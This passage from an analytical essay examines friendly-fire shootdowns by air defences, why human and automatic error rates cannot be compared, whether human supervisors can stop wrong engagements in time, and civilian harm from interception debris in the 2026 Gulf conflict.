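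The stated cause depends on who is summarising. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It leaves out the faulty equipment, so a reader would call the shootdown a human error. However, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem had appeared across the fleet and that the Navy was working to fix it. According to The War Zone, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

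### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The only official explanation of the Kuwait losses so far is CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued on 2 March. It attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", records that all six aircrew survived, and adds that the cause is under investigation. A country's air defences include fighters, so the statement is compatible with an attack by an aircraft, although many readers took the phrase to mean ground-based missiles.

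The next day, people familiar with the incident said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that one pilot had launched three missiles. In June, Naylor's *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026) also attributed the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

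The earlier explanation lasted longer than it should have. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) still claimed a "general consensus" that a Patriot was responsible, although it mentioned the reports about a fighter. It then used the incident to warn about automated weapons. The warning may be sound, but the incident is poor evidence for it.

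The fighter explanation is well supported by unnamed officials and by video, but CENTCOM has not publicly confirmed it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on CENTCOM's March statement for the three jets. An AP report of 6 December, carried as The Straits Times' *F-16 crashed in the Mid-East after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*, still attributes their loss to Kuwaiti air defences.

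It is even less clear what the pilot believed. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally send an IFF challenge and, if no friendly reply comes back, identify the other aircraft by eye. Nobody has established publicly whether the F-15Es' IFF sets were on, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the failure to identify them the most important missing piece.

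Unverified video appears to show the Kuwaiti jet close enough behind one of the F-15Es for its pilot to see it. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot suggested to The War Zone that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the Kuwaiti pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see". The former pilot found even this barely plausible for three shots. The article also mentions speculation that the attack was deliberate, in which case it would not be a misidentification.

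In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after misidentifying them in a visual check, killing 26 people. A visual check provides evidence separate from radar and IFF, but the person looking usually already has an idea of what the target is.

### The Yugiri: a shared mistake

In June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Phalanx gun of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during a naval exercise in the Pacific, well west of Hawaii. The gun hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected, and the Yugiri rescued them.

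The investigation concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still inside the gun's engagement area. The gun itself aimed at the aircraft, either by locking on to it from the start or by acquiring the towed target and then following the cable up.

The accident required both mistakes, because the aircraft would have been out of range if the officer had waited, and the early order would have done no harm if the gun had stayed on the target. The Phalanx classifies objects by their movement, so it cannot detect that one of two objects on the same cable has people inside. The officer knew the aircraft was crewed, but his order let the gun fire on either one.

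People sometimes cite this case as friendly fire by an automatic weapon. It could equally be cited as human error, since the finding concerns an officer's timing. Neither label is wrong, but anyone counting human and machine errors separately would have to choose one.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared

To calculate a rate of wrongful engagements, the natural denominator is the number of friendly and civilian aircraft that came within reach of a defence while it was ready to fire. Armed forces may know how many sorties they flew, but that doesn't give this number, because one sortie might pass no batteries and another might pass ten.

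Correct decisions not to fire also leave little public record, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew examines a doubtful track and rightly leaves it alone. The third Super Hornet near the Gettysburg became public knowledge only because the crew had fired at the other two. Records of automatic modes have the same gap, since a computer may reject thousands of friendly tracks without anybody publishing the number.

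Forces also use the two modes for different jobs. An Army manual quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* requires Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews may choose either mode for ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. People therefore handle the targets most easily confused with friendly aircraft, which makes their record look worse. In other systems, automatic modes may be the ones that look worse, because crews save them for saturation attacks, when the evidence is poorest.

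The invented figures below show how a simple total can mislead. In this example, automatic mode makes half as many errors as a crew under the same conditions, but forces use it more often during raids.

| Conditions | Who decides | Friendly tracks exposed | Wrongful engagements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Crew | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quiet | Automatic mode | 20,000 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
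| Raid | Crew | 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 250 |
| Raid | Automatic mode | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 |
| All | Crew | 101,000 | 14 | About 1 in 7,200 |
| All | Automatic mode | 30,000 | 21 | About 1 in 1,400 |

Automatic mode is twice as safe in both conditions but looks five times as dangerous when the results are combined, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Separating the results by condition resolves the paradox here, but only because the table includes the number of tracks in each condition. Nobody has published those numbers for real systems.

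Even the count of errors in each mode is uncertain, because some errors have mixed causes. The Yugiri is one example, and the Patriot shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 in 2003 is another. In Hawley's account of the shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers to ready and the computer then fired, which makes the engagement automatic. Brookings cites a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without examining the evidence independently. That makes the engagement semi-automatic. With so few cases, reclassifying one could change the result of a comparison.

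### What data would allow a comparison

Investigators would need a record of every friendly, civilian and hostile track that came within range, including those that were not fired on. Each record would have to include the mode, the sensor data, any computer recommendation, the crew's decision and how long they had to make it. It would also need the object's true identity, established afterwards from flight records or wreckage.

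A defence can avoid wrongful engagements simply by seldom firing. A fair comparison therefore needs two rates for each mode, measured under similar conditions: the share of friendly tracks it wrongly engages and the share of hostile tracks it wrongly leaves alone.

Combat will probably never supply enough wrongful engagements to compare the two modes, because no armed force could tolerate the number required. Suppose that each mode were used on the same number of friendly tracks and that one had twice the true error rate of the other. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, analysts would need roughly 75 wrongful engagements, about 50 in one mode and 25 in the other.

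Replaying recorded tracks is more practical. Engineers could run the automatic logic on recordings from real deployments and compare its choices with what the crews did. They could also give the same recordings to fresh crews in simulators. This would supply thousands of decisions, including the correct refusals to fire that now go unrecorded. Simulator crews would be under less stress than in battle because they know that nobody will die. The comparison would also favour the software if engineers had tuned it on the same recordings.

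Common definitions would help too. After the F-16 loss of December 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that the new term describes attacks on US or allied forces. A database using that definition would leave out attacks on airliners such as Iran Air 655.

### What machines might correct, and what they might repeat

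The Vincennes case is the best argument that a machine could identify targets better than people. The ship's computer had the aircraft's correct height and civilian IFF code throughout, but frightened crew members misread or ignored them. Some began to see a descent because somebody nearby had said "F-14". Software would not have made that mistake, and with a rule against firing at a climbing aircraft that sends a civilian code, it would not have fired.

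But this depends on somebody having written that rule. If the crew had set Aegis to fire at any aircraft that approached from Iran without a friendly military reply, automatic mode would have shot down the same airliner, probably sooner. An enemy can also exploit a cautious rule by imitating a civilian code and climbing before attacking.

Machines could also wait longer before firing. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, argues that forces can accept more risk to a system with nobody in it and use the extra time to identify the target. The idea suits an uncrewed launcher in the desert, but it is less useful on a ship with hundreds of sailors or beside a power station, where waiting also puts the crew or the station at risk.

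Automation would probably have corrected very little over Tehran, because a computer connected to the misaligned radar would have received the same false bearing as the operator. A check against another radar's bearings, however, might have exposed the fault before anybody could fire. Software on the Gettysburg would have had the same unreliable IFF data as the crew. The crew's belief that every friendly jet had landed would not have affected it, but it could still have fired at a friendly jet if its settings allowed fire at unknown tracks.

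One argument against automatic modes is that they repeat their mistakes. Batteries running the same software share its flaws, so under the same conditions they may all fire at the same kind of friendly aircraft within seconds. Human crews vary more. In 1988, Rogers thought the Airbus was attacking and Carlson did not, whereas two copies of one program with the same data and settings would have classified it the same way.

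People also repeat errors. The operator in Tehran fired twice, the Gettysburg's crew fired at two jets, and one Kuwaiti pilot may have shot down three. Each of these errors was repeated by only one person or crew, while a fault in a program can spread much further. But once engineers understand the fault, they can correct it on every ship, which is faster than retraining thousands of sailors, some of whom will forget what they learned.

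Requiring the crew and the computer to agree before firing could reduce mistaken engagements of friendly tracks. If each wrongly selected one friendly track in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would select the same one only once in a million. But more hostile tracks would get through. If each missed 5 per cent of them, the pair would fail to engage nearly 10 per cent. The benefit shrinks quickly when the errors have a common source. On the Gettysburg, both would have depended on the same faulty IFF equipment, so the computer's agreement would have given the captain little reason for confidence.

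## Can a human supervisor stop a wrong shot in time?

A supervisor can sometimes stop a wrong shot by a long-range missile system, if the display gives a warning before launch and the supervisor can check the target quickly. A close-in gun will usually have fired before anyone can question the shot. Even when there is enough time in theory, supervisors get bored, defer to a computer that is usually right, and lose the skills they need to judge its choices.

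### Five steps against the clock

To stop a wrong engagement, the supervisor must notice that the computer has selected a track, doubt its label, check the track against other information, decide to intervene, and act. All five steps must fit within the intervention time.

Suppose a missile battery in automatic mode selects a friendly aircraft 20 kilometres away. The display marks the track 15 seconds before launch. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, so it flies for 20 seconds, and an abort command must reach it at least 2 seconds before it hits. The supervisor therefore has 15 seconds to prevent the launch, or 33 seconds in total to save the aircraft by aborting the interceptor in flight.

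In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a study using a simulated drone system, operators' median time to a first decision after an interruption was 4 to 5 seconds for simple decisions and 7 to 11 seconds for complex ones. In his slides on Patriot, Bertuccelli allows 10 to 60 seconds for checking a launch and the identity of the track. In the table below, noticing and doubting together take 7 or 11 seconds, and checking takes 10 or 30. The times for deciding and acting are illustrative.

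| Step | Quick supervisor | Slower supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the track and doubt its label | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Check it against other information | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Decide | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Act | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Total | 22 seconds | 50 seconds |

The quick supervisor is 7 seconds too late to prevent the launch but can abort the missile with 11 seconds to spare. The slower one is 17 seconds too late to abort it. Distance matters because a longer flight leaves more time to abort. Under these assumptions, the quick supervisor can save any aircraft more than 9 kilometres away, and the slower one can save only those more than 37 kilometres away. Phalanx leaves a few seconds and has no way to recall its rounds, so a supervisor would use up all the time noticing the engagement and doubting it.

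These totals are optimistic. Half of the decisions took longer than the median of 11 seconds, and the times in *Eyes on the Mission* varied widely. Each step can also fail. If a supervisor had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each of the five steps right, the whole sequence would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

The example also assumes that the supervisor has only one track to check. If the computer selected 12 tracks at once and one was a friendly aircraft, a supervisor who checked them in random order, at 10 seconds each, would take 65 seconds on average to finish checking the friendly one. Aborting all 12 engagements would be faster, but it would let the other 11 tracks through. In a saturation attack, a supervisor can therefore save the aircraft only if something draws attention to it.

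### Long quiet watches

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists have studied this decline in vigilance since the 1940s, when radar operators were failing to detect submarines. Major General Vane, who asked for the Army's human-factors review of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, described his crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

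Wrongful engagements are rare. In 2003, about 60 Patriot fire units served in a 30-day campaign and shot down two friendly aircraft. If each unit worked three eight-hour shifts a day, there was one wrongful engagement in about 2,700 shifts, and almost every supervisor would have finished the campaign without seeing one.

Automation can also make the watch harder. Hawley points out that operators of an automated system have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor, because the system has more parts. He says it is unrealistic to expect sustained high vigilance. He bases this on general research and his long experience with Patriot, rather than on measurements of how Patriot crews' attention changed during a shift.

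Devitt suggests that software could cut the uneventful periods out of a system's log and alert a person when it detects change or ambiguity. This would help with a track whose label keeps changing, but not with one that the software has misclassified with high confidence, because it would detect no ambiguity.

### Deferring to a computer that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer more than its performance justifies. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the computer gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. A supervisor who lets an automatic system fire at a friendly aircraft makes something like an error of commission, except that the system fires without the supervisor having to do anything.

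Some deference to the computer is reasonable. Suppose that the computer classifies 99 per cent of tracks correctly, the supervisor classifies 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. For every 1,000 tracks, the supervisor will wrongly disagree with the computer about 99 times and rightly disagree about 9 times. The computer is therefore right in 11 out of 12 disagreements, and an experienced supervisor will learn to distrust their own doubts. If the track may be an airliner, the supervisor should often stop the shot even though the computer is probably right, because shooting down an airliner would do so much harm.

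People also defer to a computer when they could easily find out that it is wrong. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which 40 people monitored simple gauges while doing a tracking task. Thirty-nine of them followed incorrect directions from an automated aid, although they could have checked other information that contradicted it.

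Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, also tested the kind of veto a supervisor has in automatic mode. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, she and Mitchell had 12 people, including students and military personnel, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

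During each session, commanders cancelled some targets by text message. An operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy a cancelled target. Across all four levels, operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quieter sessions. Each operator had about three chances to make this mistake in a busy session and two in a quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4 per cent.

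The difference between busy and quiet sessions was statistically significant, but the differences between levels of automation were not. Operators with the veto destroyed more wrong targets than those at the two middle levels, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as a sign of automation bias. However, operators who did everything by hand also destroyed more. With three people at each level, the experiment is better evidence that workload causes wrong shots than that vetoes do. It also shows that 30 seconds may not be enough if the operator has to remember a message that gives the reason to stop.

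A more recent experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

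The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the civilians. (The paper's text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, while its summary tables give 14 and 23.) The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials.

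Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer.

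The experiment also differs from air defence in ways that probably reduced automation bias. Participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator usually sees a track that the computer has already labelled. The advice was also randomly right or wrong, so participants never got used to a machine that was nearly always right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a classifier could therefore make its remaining errors harder for a supervisor to catch.

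### Losing the skill to judge

A supervisor who no longer identifies targets by hand gradually becomes worse at it. Hawley distinguishes a short-term loss from a long-term one. In the short term, operators who have only been watching are slower to detect an abnormal situation and need time to understand it before they can intervene. Over months, they lose basic proficiency through lack of practice, as airline pilots can when they rely too much on automated flight controls. In laboratory experiments, people who used the most highly automated aids similarly had trouble when they had to do the task manually again.

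Cummings and Mitchell's experiment suggests that having more time to watch does not fully make up for doing less of the work. Operators whose drones fired automatically had fewer tasks and scored somewhat better on questions about the current situation. But they were no better at predicting what would happen next, which a supervisor needs to do to stop a shot before launch.

Routine training can hide the problem. In his 2007 review, Hawley uses Klein and Pierce's term "experiosclerosis" to describe crews who believe they are ready for combat because they are good at the drills. A crew can perform every step of a standard engagement perfectly without ever having had to decide that the computer was wrong. The Army also reassigned many Patriot operators before they became experts, so they had little skill to lose.

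### Measuring the human's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on how much a person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share of responsibility as the part of the outcome's uncertainty that remains once you know what the computer chose:

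share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is whether the system fires at a track and *Y* is how the computer classified it. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The person's share is zero if they always go along with the computer, because its classification then determines whether the system fires, and 100 per cent if their choices have nothing to do with the computer's.

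Suppose 100 tracks appear and the computer selects 20 of them. The supervisor vetoes one and leaves the rest alone, so the system fires at 19.

1. If you don't know the computer's choices, each track has a 19 per cent chance of being fired at. The entropy is about 0.70 bits.
2. If you do know them, there is no uncertainty about the 80 tracks that the computer left alone. Each of the 20 it selected has a 5 per cent chance of a veto, which gives an entropy of about 0.29 bits.
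3. Averaged over all 100 tracks, the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.29, or about 0.057 bits.
4. The supervisor's share is 0.057 / 0.70, or about 8 per cent.

This score measures the supervisor's influence, not the quality of the supervisor's choices. A supervisor who tossed a coin for every track would score 100 per cent. The score also leaves out the consequences of each decision, so the supervisor's share would be 8 per cent whether the veto saved an airliner or let a missile through. "Responsibility" here means causing the outcome, and a low score does not show whether anyone deserves blame.

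To predict the share, Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the computer each have some ability to tell targets from non-targets, and that the person combines both sources of evidence as well as possible. If the computer's ability is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero. This applies when the person and the computer give similar relative weights to missing a target and mistaking a non-target for one. If their weightings differ greatly, a rational person will rely less on even a much better computer. For example, a Patriot crew with many friendly jets overhead should be wary of software designed with nuclear war in mind.

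The model assigns the same share of responsibility to a person who must approve each shot and a person who can only veto it, provided they have the same information. Douer and Meyer note that this ignores time. That is a serious omission in air defence, because if the supervisor is still deciding when time runs out, a system that needs approval holds fire, while one that fires unless vetoed takes the shot.

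Douer and Meyer (2019) later tested the model on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asking 60 students to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and longer rectangles were more likely to be defective. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Half of the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. Everyone did 100 trials with an accurate system, which sorted 87 per cent of items correctly, and 100 with a weaker one, which sorted 69 per cent correctly.

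| Student's task | Automated system | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly good except for students who had the hard task and the accurate system. These students should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it, which made them less accurate than the system would have been alone.

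This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. The students saw their own evidence for up to 30 seconds and learned after every trial whether they had been right, which may have encouraged them to rely on themselves. Air defence supervisors can make both mistakes, and one who was overconfident would veto good shots and let missiles through.

Douer and Meyer think that people contribute most when they have something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. A supervisor who has just heard on the radio that two jets are coming home can add far more than one who sees only the same radar track as the computer.

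People also seem to notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system left each group six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and participants could also reject all of them. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve their choices. Only the group with a single option did better, because that option was the right one in every emergency except the last.

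In the last emergency, every option led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They could reject the option, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues argue that rejecting it was not a real choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone. A supervisor's veto is more useful because it can save an aircraft, but it feels much less useful when the track may be a missile and the only alternative to firing is to let it keep approaching.

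### Is reliable supervision too much to ask?

Hawley thinks reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". The US military has long required its air defences to remain under "positive human control", but he says nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met when little more than "a warm body" is at the controls. He regards a system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

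He describes present systems as stuck on a "dangerous middle ground" because they are not reliable enough to work without people, and people are not good at stepping in when the systems fail. He still accepts automatic modes against large missile attacks, so he concludes that forces should use them sparingly, expect occasional accidents, and not count on the supervisor to prevent them.

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defences has become "meaningless" in some situations because the systems are too fast and complex for people to deliberate, and because forces have gradually handed more of each decision to the machines. Operators are left with a small but impossibly complex role and are unintentionally "set up to fail". Bode and Watts think meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to know enough about the surrounding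 situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice and abort the engagement.

They also worry that this sets a precedent that could undermine any future treaty requiring meaningful human control. Governments rarely say in public that a minimal human role is acceptable, but decades of operating such systems have made it seem normal.

The detailed cases in their report are all failures, in which air defences shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They can show how supervision fails, but not how often, because successful interventions seldom become public. The worked example above also suggests that control need not be meaningless everywhere, since a supervisor with 33 seconds and a fast check has a real chance of stopping a wrong shot, while one with three seconds has almost none. On the evidence so far, Hawley's claim that nobody should rely on supervision is well supported for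 fast or crowded engagements, but the stronger claim that supervision achieves nothing is not.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Longer training has the most advocates, but the evidence for it is mixed. Cummings cites one study in which training reduced automation bias and another that conflicts with it. The West Point results are encouraging, but they come from comparing two different groups, not from measuring one group before and after training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea".

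The content of crews' training may matter more than its length. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and false tracks would be an obvious choice. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people seem to watch a system more carefully after seeing it fail indirectly supports this. Hawley warns that simulators are poor at reproducing extreme situations, which are the ones in which a supervisor has to intervene. Too many false tracks could also teach crews to hesitate over real missiles, for example if one track in ten is false in training but one in 100,000 is false in war. No controlled trial has shown that drills with false tracks reduce wrongful engagements by air defence crews.

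Making people accountable for their decisions has better experimental support. Cummings describes a flight-simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. It is unclear how well this would work in combat, where crews already know that lives depend on them. Cummings also warns that people feel less responsible when they work in groups, and that a computer may act as one more member of the group. The larger fire coordination centres that the Army tried after 2003 may have this drawback, although more people may also bring more information.

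Displays that show why the computer classified a track as it did should shorten the "doubt" and "check" steps. A supervisor who sees "missile: steep descent, no IFF reply" knows at once what to question. Cummings notes that the crew of the Vincennes had no display of how fast the airliner's height was changing. But extra help can also make performance worse. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one display highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and suggested how to avoid them. In busy sessions, operators with this display scored worse than everyone else, including those with a plain table of text, because they spent too much effort rearranging their schedules. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs get users to verify the computer's answer independently, and that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase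 misplaced trust.

A second source of identification provides that independent check. The evidence for it comes from Douer and Meyer's model and from the accidents in which crews lacked a second source, not from a trial. It helps most if it appears on the same screen. In the worked example, if the slower supervisor could check the track in 5 seconds instead of 30, the total would fall from 50 seconds to 25, which is quick enough to abort the missile. Information obtained by telephone may be just as good but arrive too late.

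Limiting the automatic mode to certain classes of target reduces the number of wrong shots that a supervisor has to catch. If the computer may fire only at ballistic missiles, it will not fire at a correctly classified airliner, even if the supervisor is not paying attention. The limit depends on correct classification, and it failed to protect the F/A-18 in 2003, when the battery was in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles only. It is still probably the most dependable of these remedies for aircraft that the system classifies correctly, because it does not require anyone to react in time.

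### Control at the moment of activation

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became central to the international debate on autonomous weapons. People disagree about what such control requires. Bode and Watts focus on the moment of use, but the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that humans can exercise control when they decide to activate the weapon, so live supervision is not always required.

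Vehicle protection supports Wood's position. A tank commander has no time to supervise an engagement, but can check that no friendly soldiers are close before switching the system on. The commander knows what the system will fire at and roughly what will happen. Adding a supervisor with a veto would not give anyone more control, and it might create a scapegoat. Douer and Meyer warn that people can bear the moral and legal blame for a system's failure that they had little power to prevent.

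Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that "command" describes the relationship between people and machines better than "control", which they think implies managing a machine's every move. Under mission command, a philosophy that many Western armed forces share, a commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to work out the details. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has also moved away from the term "meaningful human control" and now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

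The comparison with subordinates has a weakness. A lieutenant ordered to shoot down missiles will understand, without being told, that the order does not cover an airliner descending like one. Fixed software will fire at anything that meets its conditions. The person who activates it therefore has to foresee what might meet those conditions, but cannot foresee each target.

How much this matters depends on where the system is activated and for how long. Suppose a friendly aircraft that meets the conditions for automatic fire crosses the zone once every 100 hours on average. A commander who activates the system for ten minutes, after a warning of incoming missiles, runs about a 1 in 600 risk that it will fire at such an aircraft, and can reasonably claim to have controlled what the weapon did. A commander who leaves it on for 30 days should expect about seven such engagements, but cannot know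 when activating it when they will happen or who will be on board.

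## How are bystanders harmed when a defence fires?

A defence can injure people on the ground even when it correctly identifies and fires at an enemy drone. Interceptors sometimes explode too low, or malfunction and fall to the ground. Wreckage falls even after a perfect hit, and gun rounds that miss the target land elsewhere. A system that protects a tank sets off an explosion close to any soldiers walking beside it, and a gun can malfunction and injure its own crew.

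### Falling debris

An interception breaks up a weapon, but the pieces keep moving. If an interceptor hits a drone flying at 50 metres a second at a height of 1,000 metres, the wreckage takes about 14 seconds to fall and can travel roughly 700 metres forward. Air resistance shortens this distance, especially for light pieces. The wreckage may include fuel, an unexploded warhead and the remains of the interceptor.

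In the 2026 war with Iran, Gulf air defences stopped most of what Iran fired. The United Arab Emirates had detected 812 drones by 3 March and intercepted 755 of them, or 93 per cent, according to official figures collected by Reuters (2026). But interceptions also caused casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports at least 11 civilians killed and 268 injured across the Gulf states by 16 March, most of them migrant workers, and attributes some of the deaths to falling debris.

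On 17 March, debris from an intercepted ballistic missile killed a 47-year-old Pakistani man, Ismail Salim Khan, in Abu Dhabi, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm. Airwars reports that debris killed two more people and injured three on a street in the city nine days later. On 1 April, debris from an intercepted drone killed a Bangladeshi expatriate in Fujairah, according to Balasubramanian (2026). In a separate conflict, debris from a Houthi missile that Saudi forces had intercepted hit an office tower in Riyadh on 3 December 2026 and injured four people, according to Qatar Day (2026).

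These accounts rely mostly on official statements. Governments have a reason to say that debris from a successful interception caused the harm, because blaming debris implies that the defence worked. Airwars is more careful and calls several of the interceptions "alleged".

The average harm per interception seems to be small. The war had injured 188 people in the Emirates by 1 April, and the country's forces had already intercepted 927 drones and ballistic missiles by 3 March. Even if debris had caused every injury, that would be about one injury for every five interceptions, and the true rate must be lower because the injury count covers a longer period. But the average includes interceptions over desert and sea, so it probably understates the harm from an interception over a crowded district.

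### The Bahrain explosion

Before dawn on 9 March 2026, an explosion damaged about 60 homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra, and injured 32 people. Four were in serious condition, including a 17-year-old girl with head and eye injuries and two young children with leg injuries. Iran was attacking the island's oil refinery that night.

Bahrain's government and CENTCOM both blamed an Iranian drone for the 9 March incident, and CENTCOM called reports of a failed Patriot a "LIE". On 21 March, in response to questions from Reuters, Bahrain acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot missile was involved. *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident* (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said that the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in the air and saved lives. Bahrain would not say whether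 its own forces or US forces had fired the missile, and Reuters found that neither Bahrain nor the United States had provided evidence of a drone.

Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, three researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, examined videos and satellite images for *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor was passing over the neighbourhood when the explosion happened. They believe the interceptor caused most of the damage.

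The main evidence is a video filmed about a kilometre from a Patriot site near the city of Riffa. An interceptor takes off at a low angle, starts to descend and disappears behind a building, and there is a flash 1.3 seconds later. The top of the building was 2 degrees above the camera's horizontal. The interceptor was 5,400 to 6,100 metres away when it disappeared, depending on which launcher fired, so it was roughly 190 to 215 metres higher than the camera. The camera was about 40 metres above sea level, so the interceptor was about 240 metres above sea level and still descending.

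The interceptor then had another 1,000 to 1,700 metres to travel to the damaged streets. To cover that distance in 1.3 seconds, it would have needed to average about 770 to 1,300 metres a second, which is plausible for a missile that can reach 1,500. The absence of a bang in the video is also consistent with an explosion in Mahazza, about 7 kilometres away. The video ends 19 seconds after the flash, and sound travels only about 6.5 kilometres in that time.

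The evidence about who operated the battery is less direct. Patriot equipment has been at the Riffa site since at least 2009, but Bahrain had none of its own until 2024. The site's unpaved roads and protective walls resemble those of an American site in Qatar, while Bahrain's two known sites have paved roads and permanent buildings. Reuters showed the analysis to three outside specialists, who found no reason to dispute its conclusion.

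Bahrain and Lewis's team now agree that a Patriot exploded in the air above people's homes, which fits the damage spread along four streets. They disagree about whether it hit a drone. Lewis's team thinks a hit is less likely because they found no drone debris, but they could not establish why the interceptor exploded. The missing debris is only modest evidence because the search depended on what residents and officials happened to film.

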